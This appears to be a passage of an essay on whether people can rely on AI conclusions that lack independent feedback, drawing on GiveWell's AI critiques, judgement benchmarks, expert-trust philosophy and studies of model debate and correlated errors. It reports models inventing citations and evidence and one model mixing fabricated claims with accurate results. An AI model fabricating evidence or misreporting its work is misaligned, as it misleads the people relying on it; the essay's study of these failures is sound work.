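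Staff estimated that about 85% of the critiques weren't useful. Some wouldn't have changed any decision, and others were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's methods or were about flaws in data it doesn't use. In December 2025, staff had the informal impression that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%, but they hadn't repeated the test.

Six of the 17 critiques worth pursuing were new to the staff. At 75 minutes per area, each new issue took about 75 minutes of work, before anyone investigates it. This is worth the time if even one of the six turns out to matter for a programme that receives tens of millions of dollars. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether the same time spent reading the literature would have found more. GiveWell replied that it hadn't rigorously compared the two.

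Staff could easily assess some critiques because they could follow the reasoning themselves. One of the model's critiques concerned malnutrition programmes, which weigh children when they are at their worst and again at discharge. Children's weight fluctuates, so some would have gained weight without treatment, and the comparison therefore overstates the benefit. Staff agreed that this probably inflated their estimate.

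A critique of syphilis testing is similar. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pregnant women have syphilis, and a test wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of those who don't. The test will produce about 50 false positives and at most 10 true ones, so at least about five in six women who test positive won't have syphilis. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but whether it matters for a real programme depends on how accurate the tests are and how common syphilis is in each district, and GiveWell hadn't yet modelled that.

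### Sound concerns with invented evidence

Another of the model's arguments was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. Staff found this plausible and plan to ask officials about it. But the evidence the model cited was a set of 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, which it couldn't substantiate when staff asked for details. A quick literature search found no sign of them either. The model also cited World Health Organization alerts about penicillin that staff believe it made up, and often gave figures without a solid basis, such as a "15-25%" loss of cost-effectiveness.

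Checking citations would have caught the invented focus groups, but a strict reader might then have rejected the concern along with the false evidence. Staff could separate the concern from the evidence because they knew enough about water programmes to see that it made sense on its own. A reader new to the subject might have accepted or rejected both.

GiveWell concluded that AI critiques help most in areas where staff have read the least. For syphilis, the literature overview included studies they hadn't seen, while for bed nets, which they know very well, the model rarely raised anything they hadn't considered. This is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it, since the model produced two new issues for syphilis and one for bed nets. If it holds, staff who know an area least get the most new ideas from the model but are also least able to tell which of them are wrong. When GiveWell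 later reviewed the syphilis literature itself, it found studies that the deep research feature had missed.

### What feedback the staff had

Staff had good independent feedback on some points. They knew which data GiveWell's calculations used, so they could tell when a critique misdescribed the calculations. They could also search for a cited focus group and fail to find it.

While the AI trial was under way, a separate team at GiveWell spent several weeks looking for problems in the programme of preventive malaria drugs, and the model raised some of the same concerns as the team. An outside reviewer of the malaria vaccine work had independently given high priority to another concern the model raised, that extra vaccine doses would strain health workers. A forum reader objected that the model might have picked up such points from GiveWell's own writing online. GiveWell replied that they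 were not in the documents it supplied or in its public writing on those topics. The overlap is reasonable evidence that the model can find problems that knowledgeable people also find, although both may have learned of them from the same published research.

The staff had almost no feedback on whether they were right to dismiss the rest. The 85% is the share of critiques they judged not useful, and they based that judgement partly on their prior view of what affects cost-effectiveness. If the whole team shares a blind spot, a critique that exposes it will look irrelevant to all of them. Investigating ten randomly chosen dismissed critiques would give some idea of how often this happens.

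Several of the critiques could lead to feedback that doesn't exist yet. The preventive malaria drugs come as a three-day course, and parents give the second and third doses at home. GiveWell adjusts its estimate by 6% for missed doses, partly based on what parents report. The model suggested testing dried blood spots instead, and GiveWell plans to consider funding this. A blood test could show that the 6% is too high or too low, whatever the model or the staff expected, but the number of lives saved would still be an estimate.

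### Using more models to judge the critiques

*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a forum post by an outside developer, attributes the low rate of useful critiques to GiveWell's method. The developer repeated the exercise for water chlorination with a chain of specialised agents, for about $30 in model fees. Some agents proposed critiques, one checked their factual claims and citations, another ran the numbers through GiveWell's spreadsheet, and two debated the critiques that remained. Of 31 critiques, 28 (about 90%) survived, and the developer reports no invented evidence.

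The 90% isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15% to 30%. GiveWell's staff judged which critiques were useful in the original trial, whereas language models filtered them in this one. The developer acknowledges that the filters may be too lenient. Readers also pointed out that the new system used a different model, which may have been exposed to GiveWell's published results.

Parts of the design do add independent information. An agent that looks up a citation can find that it doesn't exist, and a spreadsheet calculates the same number whatever answer the model predicted. The debate between agents adds much less, and GiveWell had found that AI was no help in filtering its own critiques. GiveWell's staff replied to the post that they had since built a better multi-agent system of their own. A fairer comparison would have the same staff rate critiques from both systems without knowing which system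 wrote each one.

### Fields where answers arrive

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where a proof checker gives a clear result within minutes or hours. A model can try thousands of proofs and discard every one that fails. Meiklejohn describes FunSearch, a system that used the same approach to find new solutions to mathematical problems. A language model wrote programs, the system ran them, and a test supplied by researchers scored the results, so the model didn't have to judge its own programs.

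Forecasts can be compared with outcomes once their questions resolve, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. A track record is stronger evidence, especially a long one. Suppose a model gives 70% to events that happen half the time. Over ten forecasts, there is a 17% chance that at least seven of the events happen anyway and the model looks well calibrated. Over 100 forecasts, the chance that at least 70 happen is less than one in 10,000. Someone with a single six-month forecast and a decision to make today can use the forecaster's record on similar questions, but can't check this forecast.

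Researchers have built similar tests for judgement about science. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics had obtained but not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have read them. *Proof of Time* gives models only the evidence available before a certain date and asks them to predict later events, such as how often other researchers will cite a paper. Those predictions can be checked against what happened, but citations measure attention, and a wrong paper can attract a lot of it.

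*rTaste* (2026) compares AI agents' forecasts with the results of 415 experiments that the agents proposed after reading a recent paper. The forecasts were more accurate than the base rate, but the agents' own reading and searching did not make them measurably more accurate than the same model acting only as a judge. The agents were also worse at judging their own proposals. Three language models audited the results, so even here some of the feedback came from models.

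*TasteVal* (2026) also tests judgement about experiments, and compares AI systems with human experts. Success on tests like these may not carry over to questions that have no results to check against.

### Judging AI safety proposals

Research on AI safety often tries to reduce risks from systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can wait for an outcome before choosing what to fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for such research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

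The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. A model that guessed would average 50%, and with 92 pairs it would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been about 40%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

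It also matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to.

Models that were strong at other tasks did not always do well. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues report that both scored near chance.

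These scores measure agreement with experts, who had no independent feedback either. Baig and colleagues write that they have to use human judgement as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify. A model would therefore lose points if it identified a flaw the experts had missed, and it would score 100% if it copied their preferences perfectly, even if those preferences were bad.

The researchers often disagreed, too. Before discussion and filtering, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the others only 53% of the time. Among strongly confident judgements after discussion, agreement rose to 68%, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further. The filtering makes the test more consistent by removing pairs on which experts were unsure or nearly indifferent, but a funder choosing between two promising proposals is likely to face pairs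 like these.

In recordings of the discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Those researchers could have checked the proposal or the literature. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. Experiments could settle some of these now, and others only once the systems exist. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and they might still have disagreed after both projects were finished.

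## The argument against accepting conclusions that cannot be checked

Four premises make up the case against accepting a model's conclusion on a question such as which AI safety proposal to fund:

1. A reader may rely on a conclusion only if they can check it, or have good evidence that its source is reliable on questions of that kind.
2. Checking citations tests the cited facts. It doesn't test how the model weighed them or what it inferred from them.
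3. On some questions, no independent feedback is available.
4. Success on checkable questions is only weak evidence of reliability on questions without feedback.

If these premises are true, readers facing questions without feedback should use the model's output to find sources and arguments, but should not accept its conclusion. Premises 2 and 3 rule out checking the conclusion, and premise 4 removes the usual reason for trusting the model without a check. The argument also assumes that the reader has no other good evidence of the model's reliability.

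Some people already work this way. In *How I use AI*, Stolovitz (2025) describes language models as "secondary librarians" and doesn't regard ChatGPT as a credible expert, because it has no real opinions. The argument above would apply equally to a model with firm and consistent opinions if nobody could test whether they were right.

### Two systems with perfect citations

Suppose a foundation can fund work to prevent either engineered pandemics or nuclear war. If neither disaster happens in the next 30 years, nobody will know whether the grant helped prevent them. The foundation asks two AI systems which option is better, and each writes a report. Both systems find the same studies, and every citation is accurate.

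The balanced system weighs the evidence correctly. In points, it gives 50 to pandemics and 48 to nuclear war, so it recommends pandemics. The tilted system counts every consideration in favour of nuclear work 10% too heavily, so it gives nuclear war 52.8 points and recommends that instead. Neither report includes these scores. Each lists the considerations on both sides and then states that one option is stronger "on balance".

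Because the recommendations conflict, the foundation knows that at least one is wrong, but it can't tell which by checking the citations. If it initially thinks each system is equally likely to be the balanced one, it should still think so after opening every link, because both systems would always pass that check. If it had bought only the tilted system's report, it would have seen no sign of a problem.

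The tilt changes the recommendation only when the question is close. If the correct points were 60 for pandemics and 40 for nuclear war, the tilted system would give nuclear war 44 and still recommend pandemics. But a foundation that makes many close decisions would lose more, because the tilt pushes them all the same way.

The example shows that a conclusion can be wrong even when every citation is correct, but it doesn't show how often real systems are biased, or by how much.

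### Trusting experts whose work you can't check

Premise 1 may seem to demand too much, because people routinely accept conclusions they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gives the example of his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He never gathered the evidence himself, and he couldn't do so for everything he believes. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. He also thinks it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A patient who reads a little and diagnoses themselves will probably do worse than one who trusts a doctor.

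Premise 1 allows for this, since under it good evidence about the source can substitute for checking. It is harder to say whether readers have such evidence about a model. On Hardwig's account, the layperson needs good reasons to believe that the expert has done the necessary inquiry, and inquiry makes experts more accurate only where it is an effective way to settle the question. A deep research agent does inquire, and the reader can often see which pages it opened. But nobody has shown that reading 500 pages makes anyone's verdict on pandemics versus nuclear war more accurate. Hardwig also accepts that a layperson cannot rationally defer to experts without a way to find out who they are.

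Another of Hardwig's points does weaken premise 1. He argues that a layperson who ends up with a lesser expert still gets a better opinion than their own. The tilted system is right on every question that isn't close, so a reader who knows nothing and has to decide today might do better by following it than by guessing. But the reader first needs some reason to think the system is a lesser expert and not just a fluent writer. A little evidence of that may be enough when the alternative is guessing. Premise 1 is therefore too strict as an all-or-nothing rule, because how much evidence a reader needs depends on what they would otherwise do and how much harm a mistake would do.

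Some philosophers go further than Hardwig and hold that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that evidence about the speaker can quickly remove this entitlement. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You would be reasonable to believe them until you opened your eyes and saw they were wearing a blindfold.

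*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions about a large collection of documents and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models rated their confidence at 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers, or for about 50% under a revised scoring method. A confident tone is therefore a poor reason to believe a model, at least on questions like these.

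Hardwig holds that a layperson who trusts a source has good reasons but no evidence for the claim itself. Almassi rejects this view in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. The dispute makes little difference to premise 1, because on either view a reader needs good reasons to trust the source.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree. The foundation is in the same position when it has two conflicting reports. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use. The last column of the table shows how they apply to language models, which he did not discuss.

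| Kind of evidence | With human experts | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | Weaker, because a model can write a fluent reply to almost any objection |
| Agreement | More experts take one side | Depends on how often models make the same mistakes |
| Credentials and ratings | Degrees, licences, the opinions of senior colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly on questions with known answers |
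| Interests and biases | One expert works for a company with a stake in the answer | The developer's interests may be clear, but a tilt on one question usually isn't |
| Track record | One expert has often been right before | Useful where answers arrive, missing where they don't |

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He points out that novices can sometimes assess them without an expert, because a claim they can't check when it is made may become obvious later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if the novice doesn't understand it.

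Goldman adds that if astronomers with good records train others or vouch for them, the novice has some reason to trust those people too. Trust cannot spread this way on the foundation's question, because no one has a record of correct verdicts on which disaster to spend money preventing.

### Cognitive islands

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject a cognitive island if only an expert can recognise an expert. Such a subject has no test of expertise that an outsider can understand, and no link to another subject that has one. Car repair isn't an island, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Particle physics has no such test, but it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen suggests that morality and aesthetics are likely islands. He calls a subject a "cognitive swamp" if its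 tests and links exist but are hard for outsiders to use.

The charity estimate discussed earlier is partly linked in this way. The methods used in the medical trials it relies on have a record of producing drugs that work, but no similar record supports its moral judgements. A reader can therefore have good reason to trust one part of a model's answer and almost none to trust another.

Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on an island. A person with fairly sound moral judgement may be able to pick a good moral adviser. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a bad one, who will make their views worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest, because their own mistakes lead them to choose advisers who share those mistakes.

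Nguyen writes about human advisers, but readers can choose models in the same way. If a foundation tries several chatbots on questions whose answers it cannot check, and keeps the one whose judgement seems soundest, it will tend to choose one that shares the foundation's errors. Each later answer will then seem to confirm the foundation's views. The risk is greater with models that follow the premise of a question, since even a well-chosen model may repeat the reader's view.

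### Following the model's reasoning

Someone who defends using AI's conclusions could accept that citations let readers check only the cited facts, but reply that readers can check the inference themselves because most reports include the reasoning behind their conclusions. Goldman calls this direct justification, in which a listener comes to believe a conclusion by seeing that the premises are true and support it. GiveWell's staff did this when they followed the arithmetic behind a model's point about false positives in syphilis testing.

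The reply works well for arguments whose steps a reader can follow one at a time. It works less well for the step that matters in the two reports, where each system goes from a list of considerations to "on balance" with no intermediate lines to check. The foundation could ask each system for its weights, and would then learn that the two scores for nuclear war were 48 and 52.8 points. It still wouldn't know which score was right, but it would know that the choice was close and that a small change in the weights reversed it, which is more useful than either recommendation.

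Readers who are not experts also have trouble weighing the evidence themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle a dispute between experts by judging the issue directly, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. The reasoning a model gives may also differ from the process that produced its answer, just as the source it cites may not be the one it used.

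*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* includes an example from its own preparation. The author was working on the paper with Claude Fable 5, one of the models under test. The model presented accurate tables of results alongside three invented claims about the paper's design, with no obvious difference in tone. When confronted, it wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." Checking the numbers would not have revealed the false claims. The author found them by noticing that the explanations were inconsistent and then reading the original files. This is a single case, and it supports both sides of the argument. Reading the reasoning exposed the error, but only to someone who already knew how the experiment worked.

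### Indirect tests

Premise 3 may be too pessimistic, because a reader who can't observe the final answer can still test a conclusion indirectly. For example, the reader can repeat the question, reverse the order of the options or change the wording, and check whether the answers are consistent.

A conclusion that changes when the search is repeated deserves little trust, but one that stays the same may still be wrong, since a system tilted toward nuclear work would recommend it every time. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that searched repeatedly for materials that store methane. The agents used different strategies and often agreed on the best candidates, but they had all relied on the same incomplete database entry. Repeating the search increased confidence in this shared error as well as in the sound results.

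A more demanding test could detect the tilt without the foundation needing to know the right answer to the real question. The foundation could write an imaginary case with ten studies on each side, ask for a verdict, then swap the labels "pandemics" and "nuclear war" and ask again. A balanced system would favour the same set of studies both times, while in close cases the tilted one would favour whichever set was labelled "nuclear war".

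This test finds only the biases that someone thinks to look for. If the system gave too much weight to any consideration that came with a number, swapping the labels would not reveal it. Some apparent biases may also be justified, because there could be good reasons outside the imaginary case to treat nuclear evidence differently.

The foundation can also check the report's intermediate predictions. If the report favours pandemic work because a new detection system will spot outbreaks two weeks earlier, a trial could show within a few years whether it does. The recommendation would be weaker if the system failed. Even if it worked, that would support only one of the report's assumptions, and the foundation still wouldn't know whether two weeks' warning matters more than a better hotline between nuclear powers.

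Indirect tests therefore reduce how much premise 3 covers, but it still applies in part. It makes more sense to ask which parts of a conclusion lack feedback than whether the whole question does.

### Whether reasoning skill is general

Someone who accepts the first three premises could still argue that a model deserves trust because good reasoning is a general skill. A model that finds the cause of a software fault has to weigh evidence and reject plausible but wrong explanations. It would be odd if the model lost that ability whenever the answer could not be checked.

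There is good evidence that models that score well on one test with known answers also tend to score well on others. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.72, so coding scores accounted for about half of the variation in science scores. Predictions for a single model still had a margin of about 16 percentage points either way.

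Both of these tests have answer keys, so the correlation can't show whether skill carries over to questions without them. There is also reason to expect that it carries over only partly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that models do worse in areas where software can't easily verify the result, such as creative writing and the design of experiments. Training in those areas relies heavily on ratings by people or other models, so it rewards verdicts that raters approve of. Raters have no more feedback than the reader does about whether a verdict is right. The TASTE results described earlier also suggest that skill may not carry over, since some leading models scored near chance at choosing between AI safety proposals.

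The disagreement depends on how often a system that weighs evidence badly would still do well on checkable tests. Suppose half of all systems weigh evidence well, and 95% of those score high on these tests. If 85% of the systems that weigh evidence badly also score high, a high score raises the probability that a system weighs evidence well from 50% to only 53%. If only 30% of them score high, the probability rises to 76%. Premise 4 is plausible because the tilted system would score almost perfectly on any test without close calls. But nobody has measured these rates on questions without feedback, and nobody can measure them directly.

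### Asking a second model

If a reader can't check a conclusion, a second model's opinion may look like the next best thing. Goldman's analysis shows when it helps. Let X and Y mean that the first and second adviser each endorse a claim, which is either true or false. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

[P(X if true) ÷ P(X if false)] × [P(Y if true and X) ÷ P(Y if false and X)]

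The second bracket is what the second adviser adds. If Y would agree with X just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, the bracket equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, where the thousandth follower's endorsement is worth no more than the first's. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. With models, readers can look at measured rates instead of relying on the general principle.

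Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of responses and asked which was better. On 400 pairs with trusted labels, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three such judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

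3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

When judges share errors, a second judge's agreement adds much less to a reader's confidence. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.6% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one judge errs, the other does too about six times in ten. A reader who starts at 50% confidence would reach 92% after one judge's verdict. Agreement from a second, independent judge would raise that to 99%, but agreement from a judge with these shared errors raises it to only about 95%.

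On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the three models were right 71% of the time on average and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so combining them did not improve accuracy.

Larger studies find the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a second dataset, a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

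Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. Among 38 models, pairs still shared more errors than expected. The excess was about half as large for pairs whose writing differed most in structure as for pairs whose writing was most alike. Hossain and colleagues similarly got more independent information by adding small open models to the leading ones. A reader who wants a second opinion should therefore choose a quite different kind of model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

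Consulting other models can still be useful, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among models can beat software trained to check each step of a solution. It also describes a limit, the "shared-error floor", where every model on the panel gives the same wrong answer. On one physics problem about a particle accelerator, all four models set up the calculation the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions, when the correct figure was 3,536. An answer key exposed the mistake, but on a question with no such check, the unanimous answer would have looked like the best evidence available.

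### Debate between models

Another proposal is to have two models argue opposite sides while a person or a weaker model judges. Debate might help a reader notice a weak argument that they would miss in a single report.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in turns of up to 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

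These results are less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. With two options, guessing gives 50%, so judges who started at 41.3% would have improved even if the debate had only made them unsure. The percentages fit a final score of 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing would produce at least that many about 9% of the time. The final gap between the two groups, about 9 points, could also easily be chance. When judges answered a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

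*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain for people judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard a single adviser. Someone reading a cited report is in much the same position as the people who heard one adviser. More capable advisers may reduce accuracy further. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger one-sided advisers and became less accurate as a result.

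Debate is less reliable when the judge is a model. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose answers to coding and logic problems, a second criticise them and a weaker third judge them. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds brought no measurable improvement.

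The coding judges could check a critic's claim by working through an example. A foundation reading a debate about pandemics and nuclear war could check the facts in it, but not whether they were given the right weight. All of these experiments also used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed those answers to score the judges. A reader who trusts debate has to assume that its success in the experiments carries over to questions without known answers, which conflicts with premise 4.

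### Planted questions with known answers

A reader can also test a model by including questions whose answers they already know. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each model is and which mistakes models share. For the foundation, good examples might be past funding decisions whose results are now known but never appeared online.

The set of planted questions must be large enough to reveal a modest difference. Suppose the balanced system would get 80% of them right and the tilted system 70%. With 20 questions, the tilted system would still get 16 or more right about 24% of the time. With 100, it would get 80 or more right only about 2% of the time. The questions also have to be close enough for the tilt to matter. If only one in ten is, 100 questions provide just 10 that can reveal the tilt.

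The known answers may be wrong, too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in all of them, including incorrect solutions and ambiguous questions. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts examined. If specialists make such mistakes in physics, a foundation's list of past successes is likely to contain some, especially where a project succeeded for reasons unrelated to the decision to fund it.

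Planted questions are a good way to expose a bad system. A model that gets half of them wrong should not be trusted on the real question. A high score is weaker evidence, because planted questions already have answers and the real question does not.

### The same defect in human review

People who assess grant proposals or compare charities rarely get feedback on their verdicts either. If the argument rules out accepting a model's conclusion, it seems to rule out accepting theirs.

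This objection is largely correct. Premise 2 is about a model's citations, but it holds equally for a human reviewer's, and the other three premises apply to any source. Nguyen developed the idea of cognitive islands to describe human experts. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the COVID-19 experiment, models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged claims more accurately after a debate than the human judges did, at 78.5% against 70.1%.

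A foundation that rejects a model's verdict because nobody can check it needs another reason to accept a reviewer's verdict that nobody can check either. It may have one, such as the reviewer's years of sound decisions on related questions where the results became known. But the lack of a check on the reviewer doesn't make the model more reliable, and if neither has a track record on such questions, the foundation should treat both conclusions as tentative.

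The first of three differences that may still matter is volume. Suppose 1,000 foundations face the same close choice. If each relied on its own reviewer and the reviewers erred independently in both directions, the money would split roughly evenly, whereas if all of them used the tilted system, every one would fund nuclear work. Real reviewers read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so their errors aren't independent, but those errors are probably not identical either. Volume also has an advantage, because a developer can run thousands of label-swapping tests on a model in an afternoon, far more than any human reviewer would agree to take.

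Combining judgments may also help more with people than with models. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no method of combining model judges gave a significant improvement, even with more judges. This fits with models sharing more of their errors than people do. But the models usually started with much higher accuracy, so they had less room to improve. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, in which case adding human experts won't help much either.

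People are also easier to hold accountable. A reviewer can declare a conflict of interest, answer questions about a verdict and lose work over a dishonest one. Researchers could compare the cancer reports by funder only because they knew who had paid for each. But accountability can correct only the faults that somebody can discover, such as a hidden payment or an ignored study. An honest, thorough reviewer who consistently gave nuclear risks 10% too much weight could do so for an entire career without anyone noticing.
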